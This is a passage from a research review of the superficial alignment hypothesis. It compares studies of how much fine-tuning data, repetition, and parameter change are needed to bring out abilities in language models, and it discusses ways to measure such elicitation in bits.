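Li and colleagues present these results as evidence against the idea that less is more, and three of the four scores were still clearly rising at 500,000 examples. But the first thousand examples produced 38 to 63 percent of the total gain, depending on the test. The results support both sides, because the less-is-more argument is about the early gains and Li and colleagues' argument is about the later ones.

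Training the same student model on s1's questions with R1 traces gave 36.9 on GPQA Diamond and 59.4 on MATH500. The random thousand also matched these results, and it did slightly better than LIMO's examples on all four tests. This is more evidence that careful selection adds little when the whole pool is good.

A better student model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, still benefited from more data, but less. Going from 1,000 random examples to 100,000 raised its score from 63.5 to 67.6 on GPQA Diamond, from 86.3 to 88.5 on MATH500, and from 78.0 to 78.9 on MMLU-Pro.

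The kind of data sometimes mattered much more than the amount. On MATH500, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 72.3 after training on 10,000 examples from the OpenThoughts dataset, the same score it got after training on 500,000 of Li and colleagues' examples. On GPQA Diamond, training on a random 1,000 of Li and colleagues' examples gave a score of 37.1, compared with 37.8 for 100,000 OpenThoughts examples, although the larger set did better on the other three tests.

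### More examples or more training?

In nearly all of these studies, the larger datasets also came with more parameter updates. Sun and colleagues' model received 16 updates when trained on 100 traces and more than 3,000 when trained on 20,000. Training on 100 traces made the model worse, but that may only be because training stopped too soon. Raghavendra and colleagues used smaller batches for smaller datasets, which narrows the gap in updates, but three epochs still meant about 150 updates for 100 examples, 375 for 1,000 and 1,400 for 7,500. LIMA's 15 epochs came to about 470 updates. Some of the improvement attributed to more data could therefore come from longer training.

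In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) separated the two by fixing the number of updates. With one example per update, 51,200 updates can be one pass through 51,200 examples or 128 passes through 400. They trained three base models on long traces from the data used for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

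| Epochs | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

A single pass was the worst choice for all three models, although it used by far the most examples. The researchers had even picked the learning rate that worked best for it. Ren and colleagues likewise found that eight passes through 2,500 traces beat one pass through 20,000.

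The lower half of the table compares different numbers of examples with the amount of training held fixed. For Olmo3-7B, 400 examples worked as well as 3,200. Qwen3-8B scored about seven points higher with 3,200 examples than with 400, and Qwen3-4B scored almost 17 points higher with 6,400. More variety therefore helped two of the three models, but only once each model had seen its examples often enough. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest stopping training when the model can predict nearly every token of its training examples, since the scores stopped improving at about that point. As with LIMA, the loss on held-out examples rose while the test scores improved, so it was no guide to when to stop.

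Much of the benefit of repetition came from learning to finish. After a single pass, Olmo3-7B often kept reasoning until it hit the limit of 30,000 tokens. On GPQA, the researchers counted 792 attempts for each version:

| Epochs | Examples | Finished | Correct | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 244 | 105 | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 488 | 223 | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 781 | 317 | 40.6% |

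The number of correct answers tripled, but the share of finished answers that were correct hardly changed. The single-pass model probably finished easier questions, so the model with more repetition may also have reasoned a little better. Still, most of the difference on this test comes from learning when to stop and answer, a habit that a few hundred examples can teach. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well. Kopiczko and colleagues likewise suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the model already has, though they leave the cause as an open problem.

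They also varied the number of examples, always training Olmo3-7B for 16 epochs on mathematics traces from one of two teachers. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as teacher, from which there was more to learn, going from 400 examples to 1,600 raised the average score from 26.1 to 35.5. With the 0.6-billion-parameter version, the same increase raised it only from 20.6 to 20.8.

This study doesn't show that 400 examples beat a large dataset in normal use, because few developers stop after one pass. The OpenThoughts team ran five epochs on its 1.2 million examples, and Li and colleagues ran eight on their 500,000. Repeating a small dataset works better when computing time is the limit, but these results don't suggest that it would do better when a developer has enough computing time to repeat a large one as well.

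### How much data do developers use?

Developers of open reasoning models have mostly chosen large datasets. Kopiczko and colleagues and the *OpenThoughts* researchers give these sizes:

| Model or dataset | Fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 |
| s1 | 1,000 |
| OpenR1-Distill | 350,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1's distilled models | 800,000 |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.2 million |
| AM | 1.4 million |
| Olmo 3 | More than 2 million, for two epochs |
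| Nvidia's Nemotron Nano | 3.9 million, including reinforcement learning |

These numbers are weak evidence about how much data a model needs. The developers want one model to handle mathematics, programming, conversation and many other tasks, and each task may need its own examples. Kopiczko and colleagues also note that most developers report their number of epochs as a detail of the recipe without testing alternatives. But the sizes do show that developers trying to build the best possible model, rather than find the smallest sufficient dataset, haven't settled on a thousand examples.

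### Which claims really conflict?

Nothing in this section contradicts the claim in LIMA, s1 and LIMO that a thousand examples can produce a large gain. Performance rises steeply at the start in Raghavendra and colleagues' curves, on Sun and colleagues' medium problems and with Li and colleagues' random samples.

Studies disagree on whether scores then level off. LIMO reported a plateau after 800 examples. Sun and colleagues started from the same model, used the same test and found a rise of 11 points between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. Their result is more convincing because they drew their examples at random, whereas LIMO added lower-ranked ones, and because LIMO's own AIME scores also kept rising after 800. It is fair to say that gains level off early for MATH500, answer format and judges' preferences, but not for hard competition problems.

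LIMA's flat grades and Raghavendra and colleagues' rising scores don't conflict in the same way. LIMA measured how helpful answers seemed to a judge, while Raghavendra and colleagues measured how many were right, and the GSM8K comparison shows that these measures can give opposite results. It remains open whether the rising scores count against the superficial alignment hypothesis, since its defenders can reply that the hypothesis was never that a thousand examples would produce all possible gains.

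A rising curve also doesn't prove that the later examples teach new abilities. With 20,000 traces, Sun and colleagues' model solved much the same problems as with 2,000, but more consistently, and Olmo3-7B improved on GPQA mainly by finishing its answers. The new facts are the clearest case of something the model could not have known before, but the extra examples that taught them came with a risk of more false answers.

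## What does tuning on few examples change inside a model?

We can't tell from test scores alone whether fine-tuning taught a model something new or got it to use what it already knew, so several groups have compared tuned and untuned models directly. Some looked at which words the two models choose, and others at how many parameters have to change and which ones.

### Which words change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how often a tuned model picks a different token from its base model. The tuned model first answered a question, always taking its most probable token. For each position $t$ in that answer, the researchers gave the base model the question and the first $t-1$ tokens of the answer, then checked where the tuned model's next token, $o_t$, ranked among the base model's predictions.

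Over 1,000 prompts, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7 percent of the time and among its top three 92.2 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues call a position shifted when the tuned model's token is outside the base model's top three. Shifted positions made up 5 to 8 percent of tokens in each of three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. The tokens that shifted most often were greetings, connecting words such as "However", and the beginnings of refusals and disclaimers. Shifts were also more common near the start of an answer. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the base model would also have chosen the breed's name, weight and length.

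Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, give an example that we can follow word by word. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at \$68 a dozen, 2 dozen cupcakes at \$80 and 6 dozen cheesecakes at \$55, and the question asks for the total. The chat version of Llama 2 starts its answer like this:

| Chat version | To | find | the total cost | of | the pastries, we need to | calculate | the | cost |
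|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's first choice | a heading mark | solve | same | a comma | same | find | same | total |

The base model would have chosen 19 of the full sentence's 24 words, and the other five add no facts. But when the base model answers alone, it starts with a heading, adds the three prices without multiplying them, and gets \$203. The opening words make a step-by-step solution the most likely continuation, so a few changes of style at the start can determine how the model approaches the whole problem.

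Further on, the chat version works out \$204 + \$160 + \$330 = \$694. At the first digit of the total, the base model's first choice was 8, not 6. This counts as one changed token, just as a heading mark does, but it determines whether the answer is right. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about chess, where a weak program might agree with a strong one on 95 percent of moves, and choosing the other 5 percent could still be very hard.

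Lin and colleagues' figures are good evidence that most of the content in a chat model's answer comes from pretraining. They don't show that the base model could have produced the answer on its own, because at each position it was given the tuned model's earlier words.

### An assistant made with a prompt

If tuning mostly supplies a style, showing the model that style in a prompt should work nearly as well. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed 1,011-token text that they put before every question. It describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three sample answers. One lists types of renewable energy, one advises a detective on questioning a suspect, and one declines to help torture a friend who stole money. All three open in a friendly tone and are carefully organised.

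OpenAI's models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The table shows the averages.

| Base model | Question only | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With URIAL, a prompt containing three examples, the base Llama-2-70B's safety grade rose from 1.50 to 4.96, although only one of the examples is a refusal. Since URIAL is only a prompt, the base models must already have been able to write organised answers and refuse harmful requests. Tuning sometimes hid knowledge. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, the tuned version of Mistral answered no, while the base model with URIAL gave the new name.

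Answers score well here partly because they use the style that URIAL demonstrates, and later tests were less favourable to URIAL. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers to a question and a follow-up on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Base model | URIAL, question | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, question | Tuned, follow-up |
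|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.1) | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

On the first question, URIAL did about as well as tuning for the two models that Lin and colleagues had also tested, but clearly worse for the newer Llama and GPT-4. The tuned versions of those last two models had been through far more post-training than a thousand examples, so we can't infer from the gap how URIAL compares with something like LIMA. URIAL was weaker on follow-up questions partly because each example in its prompt contains only one exchange. When Zhao and colleagues added a second exchange to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, compared with 7.73 for its tuned version.

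They also found that some of URIAL's success came from the settings Lin and colleagues used to generate text, which always chose the most probable token and penalised repetition. With those settings and no examples, a later version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Sampling words at random therefore makes base models look worse at following instructions than they are.

The fairest comparison, by Zhao and colleagues, used the same examples for prompting and fine-tuning. They put 3 to about 250 examples in the prompt, and fine-tuned on 3 to 4,000. With Mistral-7B, the two methods gave almost identical scores on the first question up to 50 examples. Beyond that, fine-tuning kept improving, while prompting had levelled off after 10 to 30. With Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting with 20 or 30.

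Fine-tuning did, however, improve responses to follow-up messages, even though none of the training examples had a second exchange, while longer prompts made these responses worse. So fine-tuning on a few thousand examples has an effect that prompting with the same kind of example hasn't matched. It may add an ability or only make the model use an existing one in more situations.

### Training on answers without questions

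Hewitt and colleagues deleted every prompt from LIMA's examples and trained Llama-2-7B on the responses alone. Such training can teach a model what a good answer looks like, but not how an answer relates to a question.

The model tuned only on answers still answered the questions people asked. A language model compared its answers with those of a Llama-2-7B trained on the complete examples, with a correction for length. The answers-only model won 43.3 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean equal quality, while the untuned model won 2.4 percent. The result was almost the same for OLMo-7B (43.7 percent), whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pretraining. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar effect in prompts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.25 with no examples, 6.83 with three answers without their questions, and 6.95 with the questions included.

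To explain this, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a model gives a higher probability to the right response to an instruction than to a response written for a different one:

$$p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p_\theta(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction}).$$

This held for 80.4 percent of pairs in the untuned Llama-2-7B and 77.4 percent after tuning. The test probably understates how well the models match answers to requests, because a short answer to the wrong question can have a higher total probability than a long answer to the right one. A base model asked for a tiramisu recipe evidently assigns a higher probability to a tiramisu recipe than to a biography, but a still higher one to other continuations, such as a second request for a recipe. Training that makes answers of every kind more likely is then enough to make the model produce the right one.

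The training answers don't even have to be suitable. Hewitt and colleagues also trained the models on one narrow task at a time. The table shows how often each narrowly trained model's answers to general requests beat those of the same model trained on LIMA instead.

| Training data | Examples | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
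| Mathematics word problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how US states got their names, the model trained on recipes wrote a list about states with hyphens, as it would for ingredients. The model trained on word problems often ended answers to unrelated questions with the marks that come before a final number in its training data. Only the chess model failed, replying to nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because chess games open in so few ways.

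They then got a similar result with no training at all. They wrote three rules that adjust the base model's probabilities as it writes. One makes the model likelier to stop as its answer gets longer, one discourages it from repeating tokens, and one raises or lowers the probability of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. For each possible next token $w$ after the text $x$, the combined model uses

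$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x).$$

With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4 percent of comparisons, and removing any one of them lowered its win rate to between 10.4 and 16.3 percent. The rules contain no information about what the user wants, so that must come from the base model. This is some of the best evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, at least for the basic ability to respond to a request.

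It is weaker evidence about response quality. A model that wins a quarter of comparisons is still well behind one trained on LIMA, and the comparisons again measure preference. One of the narrowly trained models produced the false statement that Kentucky was named after a "Col. James Kent".

### Changing only the output layer

A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through layers that combine it with information from the earlier tokens. It then multiplies the final vector $h_t$ by a matrix $W$, the output layer, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Chen and colleagues wanted to know how much of a chat model's improvement they could get by changing $W$ alone.

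The researchers froze the rest of a Llama 2 base model and trained a correction, $\Delta W$, to make the probabilities from $(W + \Delta W)h_t$ match those of the chat version as closely as possible. They call what the correction captures superficial because the layers that relate tokens to one another are unchanged from pretraining. In the table, GSM8K and TruthfulQA scores are percentages. TruthfulQA tests whether answers are both true and informative. The harm score starts at 1, the safest.

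| Test | Size | Base model | New output layer only | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| GSM8K | 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 7B | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| TruthfulQA | 13B | 23 | 55 | 71 |
| Harm score | 7B | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm score | 13B | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Changing the output layer produced all of the improvement in safety, 78 percent of the improvement on TruthfulQA and 58 percent of that on GSM8K. With the new output layer, the model answers the bakery question step by step and gets all three subtotals right, but it adds them up to \$894, with the same wrong digit that the base model preferred. Chen and colleagues conclude that style and safety are largely superficial, while reasoning also depends on changes deeper in the model.

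The GSM8K result supports the idea of latent ability more strongly than that conclusion suggests. The frozen layers did the multiplications correctly once the model had begun a step-by-step solution, so more than half of the improvement came from calculations that the base model could already do. The rest of the improvement doesn't necessarily reflect new ability either, since changes to the inner layers might only make existing arithmetic more reliable.

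"Superficial" here also depends on where a change is, regardless of its size. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, $W$ has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million numbers. The definition counts rewriting all of them as superficial, but not changing one number in a middle layer. Later work avoids this problem by counting the bits needed to describe a change.

LIMA's examples brought out much less of the model's ability than the new output layer did. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on them raised its GSM8K score only from 3.7 to 5.8 and made it less safe, with a harm score of 4.63. So a thousand general examples may not be enough to produce a change, even if the change is superficial in Chen and colleagues' sense.

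### How few parameters are enough?

Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, limited how many parameters could change rather than where the changes occurred. They trained only a randomly chosen set of parameters and measured how much this closed the gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent. The share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increased. This pattern held across several model families, sizes and kinds of task, including for reasoning models.

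If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold 200 bytes, about two or three lines of text. A change that small can hardly contain a method for solving problems, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. This argument is weaker for larger changes, since 10,000 parameters hold as much as several pages. And if the pretrained model lost most of its points by answering in the wrong format, closing half of the gap may only mean fixing the format.

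*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines a measure, in bits, of the information a model learns from its training examples that also helps it on new ones. This total should be small in elicitation, with each further example adding less than the one before, and large in teaching, where the amount per example may rise for a while as the new ability forms. A related paper, *Bits That Count*, reports that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance, and that a few bits from one example were often enough to unlock much of a model's best performance.

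Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) ran the closest test of s1 in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1.1's 1,000 traces, once by adjusting all parameters and once with the smallest possible LoRA ($r = 1$), in which the correction to each matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

| Test | Untuned | Smallest LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
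|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 58.1 | 59.1 |

The small correction produced 73 to 90 percent of the gain from full fine-tuning, and the largest shortfall, on AIME, was three problems. It adds less than 0.03 percent to the model's parameters, but that is still close to ten million numbers, or about one for every token in the training set, so it could hold a lot of new information. The result shows that long reasoning requires only a simple kind of change, but Donoway and colleagues provide stronger evidence that tuning adds nothing new.

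Each correction is simple enough that Ward and colleagues could examine what triggers it. At every token, each of the 448 corrected matrices produces a single number that measures how strongly its correction applies. One of these numbers is large mainly around the word "Wait", and another at single-letter variables and exponents. Corrections mattered more in the parts of the model that process each token separately than in the parts that move information between tokens. When the researchers removed all the corrections from the parts that process tokens separately, the model scored below its untuned version on one of the three tests.

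They couldn't show that any single direction causes reasoning. Adding one to the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, had little visible effect until they made it more than 50 times stronger than normal. At that strength, the model tended to keep backtracking and writing "Wait". The training evidently changed more than the model's use of "Wait". This fits Li and colleagues' finding that reasoning keywords don't help without a coherent structure.

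### Which layers matter?

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' own base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The two versions of each model had nearly the same internal representations until close to the final layer. In the largest OLMo 2, a similarity measure that equals 1 for a perfect match stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. In the researchers' own fine-tuning run, the parameters also changed most in the late layers.

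Although the layers near the output change most during fine-tuning, tuning the middle layers helps most. Zhao, Gong and colleagues divided the layers into five blocks, tuned only some of them, and got the best results from the middle blocks. On GSM8K, OLMo2-7B scored 37.5 percent with one middle block tuned and 28 percent with LoRA on all layers. Tuning only the last block of the 1-billion-parameter model gave 13.5 percent, compared with 19 percent for all layers. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' result that the output layer alone can't provide all of the improvement in mathematics.

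The size of the advantage is uncertain because the researchers tried several combinations of blocks and compared the best one with the standard method. The 32-billion-parameter model's best score was 32 percent, lower than the 7-billion-parameter model's, so the test can't have measured much of what the larger model can do.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced a fifth of a base model's layers at a time with the same layers from its fine-tuned version. OLMo2-13B's MMLU score changed by at most 0.3 points. We would expect such a small effect if knowledge comes from pretraining, but swapping one block at a time could miss a change that depends on several blocks together.

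### Steering a base model into reasoning

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild a reasoning model from its base model without training the base model at all. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the reasoning model's activations for each sentence it wrote. A small network then sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 types by their activations, without being told what to look for. A type might be checking a result or backtracking.
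2. For each type, they found a vector that pushes the base model toward the reasoning model's next token when they add it to the base model's activations about a third of the way through its layers.
3. They let the base model write the answer. Wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add, and the base model then chose the token.

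Four of the nine reasoning models studied came from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a project that applies reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 base models. Another four were DeepSeek's distilled models, fine-tuned on R1's traces. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training. Three of the models have the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which makes them easy to compare. The scores are for MATH500.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Base with steering | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
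|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Supervised fine-tuning | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% |

Across all sizes and three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76 percent of the gap for the models trained with reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report 11 percent for the distilled models, although the figures in their table average 8.5 percent.

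The success with models trained by reinforcement learning is strong evidence of latent ability. For those models, the researchers steered only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens with at most 15 vectors, far too little to supply the answers. Random vectors of the same length made the base model worse than no steering, and choosing the vector type at random closed only 20 to 28 percent of the gap. Some of the improvement may still be format. Qwen2.5-32B rose from just 69.5 percent to 95.5 percent on GSM8K with steering, while the larger models recovered less on the harder MATH500. The base model also needed the reasoning model to determine when to check or backtrack.

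Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use methods it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. The s1 and LIMO results came from distillation, so this conclusion directly challenges the claim that their examples only brought out methods the model already had. It also fits Du and colleagues' finding that traces from a reasoning model work much better than long traces from an ordinary model.

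The failure to steer is weaker evidence than the success, because the vectors may have missed what distillation changed, as the researchers acknowledge. Their method rewards a vector for predicting the reasoning model's exact next token. A model trained by reinforcement learning still writes much like its base model, but a distilled model writes like R1, and a handful of vectors may not be able to reproduce R1's wording even when the reasoning is familiar.

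DeepSeek's distilled models also learned from 800,000 traces, which gave them much more opportunity to pick up new methods than s1's thousand. Ward and colleagues' small correction did work on s1.1's traces, but it acted on every layer and at every token, so it could make changes that Venhoff and colleagues' vectors could not. Using such vectors to steer Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct toward s1.1 or LIMO would test more directly whether those few examples taught it anything new.

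## Can the superficial alignment hypothesis be made testable?

Much of the evidence counts for or against the superficial alignment hypothesis depending on how we interpret the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues stated it using the terms "knowledge", "capabilities" and "formats", but didn't define them.

The hypothesis is hard to test mainly because researchers use "format" differently. Yang, Huang and colleagues counted writing out a solution step by step as format, while Chen and colleagues classified as reasoning the part of a GSM8K gain that requires changes below the output layer. If a model starts to show its working and solves more problems as a result, that supports the hypothesis under the first definition but may count against it under the second. "Capability" is just as vague, since it's unclear whether a model that solves a problem once in 64 attempts is capable of solving it.

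Saying that alignment picks out a "subdistribution" of what the model already writes doesn't make the hypothesis testable either. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so anything a tuned model writes was literally already in the base model's distribution. The hypothesis rules something out only if it also specifies how hard the text was to elicit.

One early forum critique, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, called the wording "a bit vague" but argued that the hypothesis could be refuted without pinning down its exact meaning. If it implies that a small set of examples is enough, then showing that a small set is not enough would refute it. The logic is sound, but it can't settle the matter while "sufficiently" tuned is also undefined.

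### Four different claims

People who disagree about the hypothesis are often discussing different claims:

- Fine-tuning adds no new knowledge.
- Fine-tuning adds no new capability and mostly changes style.
- A few examples are enough to reach the best score that fine-tuning can produce.
- A few examples are enough for a large gain.

Raghavendra and colleagues attributed the first three to LIMA and concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". Their versions are stricter than the original, which allowed for a little knowledge from later training and didn't include a claim about reaching the best score. Their results on recent news events and larger training sets refute the strict versions, but not the claim about a large early gain.

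The claim about capability is the most disputed. Yang's thesis defends it in its strongest form, and Venhoff and colleagues' results on distilled models count against it. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) defend it for chat assistants in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They gave base models example answers and rough hints about what the response should contain. The base models' responses were then as similar to those of tuned models as the tuned models' responses were to one another. The hints weaken this result because they supply part of the content, a little like the French–English dictionary in Greenblatt and colleagues' translation example.

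Evidence about one of these claims is often weak evidence about the others. For instance, more examples may only make a model more reliable at what it can already do, and a single example can teach it a new fact.

### Lambert's objection to "superficial"

Nathan Lambert accepts most of the claim about capability but rejects the hypothesis. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he compares a base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car. Teams start the season with a new chassis and engine, then make the car much faster by working on everything around them. The Allen Institute for AI similarly raised the average score of its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48 by improving its post-training, with most of the pretraining unchanged.

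Lambert's post calls the superficial alignment hypothesis "another name" for this view, but argues that LIMA got important intuitions right "for the wrong reasons". A few thousand examples can improve a model's results on chat tests, but these gains don't always carry over to harder abilities. Lambert also argues that the changes are far from superficial. After reinforcement learning on some math problems, a base model can learn to write out a full chain of thought and then score higher on many reasoning tests.

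Lambert grants that post-training can teach new skills, but finds it hard to know when a skill is entirely new and thinks eliciting existing skills is far more efficient. Lambert is more cautious in the September 2026 edition of the textbook on reinforcement learning, where the elicitation view is "likely to become the correct view only when applying a lighter post-training recipe", because developers of the leading models now spend so much more on post-training. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU hours for R1's reinforcement learning, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million it had used for pretraining. By 2026, a single experiment on scaling up reinforcement learning could take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours.

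A large amount of training computation is weak evidence that training adds new abilities, because it can take a lot of computation to find a very small change to the model. To settle the question, we would need to measure the size of the change separately from the computation used to find it.

### Measuring a task in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They ask how long a program has to be to do a task well, and how much shorter it can be if it has access to a pretrained model.

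A task $T$ consists of possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs, and a rule $S$ for scoring an output. For grade-school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and $S$ gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program $P$ is its average over the inputs,

$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[S(x, P(x))].$$

The task complexity at a score $\delta$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

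$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program has to be self-contained. To solve 90 percent of the word problems, it would need to include everything required to read English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Now suppose the program can also use a model's weights, written $\theta$, at no cost. The conditional complexity is

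$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

where $P_\theta$ is the program with access to the weights. The difference between the two, $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the information that the model contains about doing the task at that level. It can't be much larger than the shortest description of the weights themselves, because a program could always include the whole model.

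In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks have a high $C(T_\delta)$ but a low $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ when $\theta$ is a pretrained model. The definition doesn't mention knowledge, capabilities or format. Anyone using it must also name a task, a scoring rule and a score, so a result about people's preferences can't be substituted for one about correct answers.

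### How examples, adapters and prompts become programs

Researchers have argued for the hypothesis by adapting models with few training examples, with changes to few parameters, or with only a change to the prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn each method into a Python script plus the data it needs, and count the bits in both. They don't count the general-purpose libraries that the script calls.

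When the program uses a training set, it stores the examples in compressed form, fine-tunes the model on them, and then answers the test questions. It compresses the examples by arithmetic coding, using the model's own probabilities. A token to which the model gives probability $q$ takes about $-\log_2 q$ bits, so predictable text takes little space. In the earlier example, a base model gave probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.05 to "Paris", a full stop and the end-of-turn marker. Storing that answer takes 3.3 + 1.0 + 4.3 = 8.6 bits. At the probabilities after training, it would take 0.4 bits. The fine-tuning loss and the compressed size are therefore the same quantity in different units.

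The program decompresses one batch of examples, trains on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* explains a similar procedure with two people, Alice and Bob, who start with identical models. Alice sends Bob one compressed answer at a time, and both update their models identically after each one. At the end, Bob has the same trained model as Alice, although she never sent him any parameters.

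An adapter is a small set of added parameters, such as a LoRA correction. The program stores each parameter directly, usually at 16 bits. A prompt is text, so the program compresses it as it does training examples and puts it before each question.

LIMA's training set contains about 750,000 tokens. If we assume that the compressed text takes 2 bits per token, its size is

$$750{,}000 \times 2 = 1{,}500{,}000 \text{ bits} \approx 190 \text{ kilobytes}.$$

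Suppose the task is to answer LIMA's test prompts, scored by the share of answers that people judge at least as good as GPT-4's. LIMA scored 43 percent, so the complexity of reaching 43 percent, given LLaMA, is at most about 190 kilobytes plus a short script. LLaMA's 65 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 130 gigabytes, almost 700,000 times as much as the 190 kilobytes.

The same units allow comparisons between methods. Ward and colleagues' smallest LoRA correction has about one number for every token of s1.1's training data. At 16 bits per number and 2 bits per token, storing the examples to repeat the training takes about an eighth of the space of storing the correction. Even a correction that is a tiny share of the model's parameters can therefore take more space than necessary to describe what the model learned.

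### What the measurements found

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion). They mostly used versions from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before developers add more specialised data. The tasks were GSM8K, IFEval and English-to-French translation, with translations scored by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The table shows some of the shortest programs they found for these early versions.

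| Model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, translation | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 BLEU |
| Olmo 3 7B, GSM8K, best score | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B, IFEval, best score | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% |
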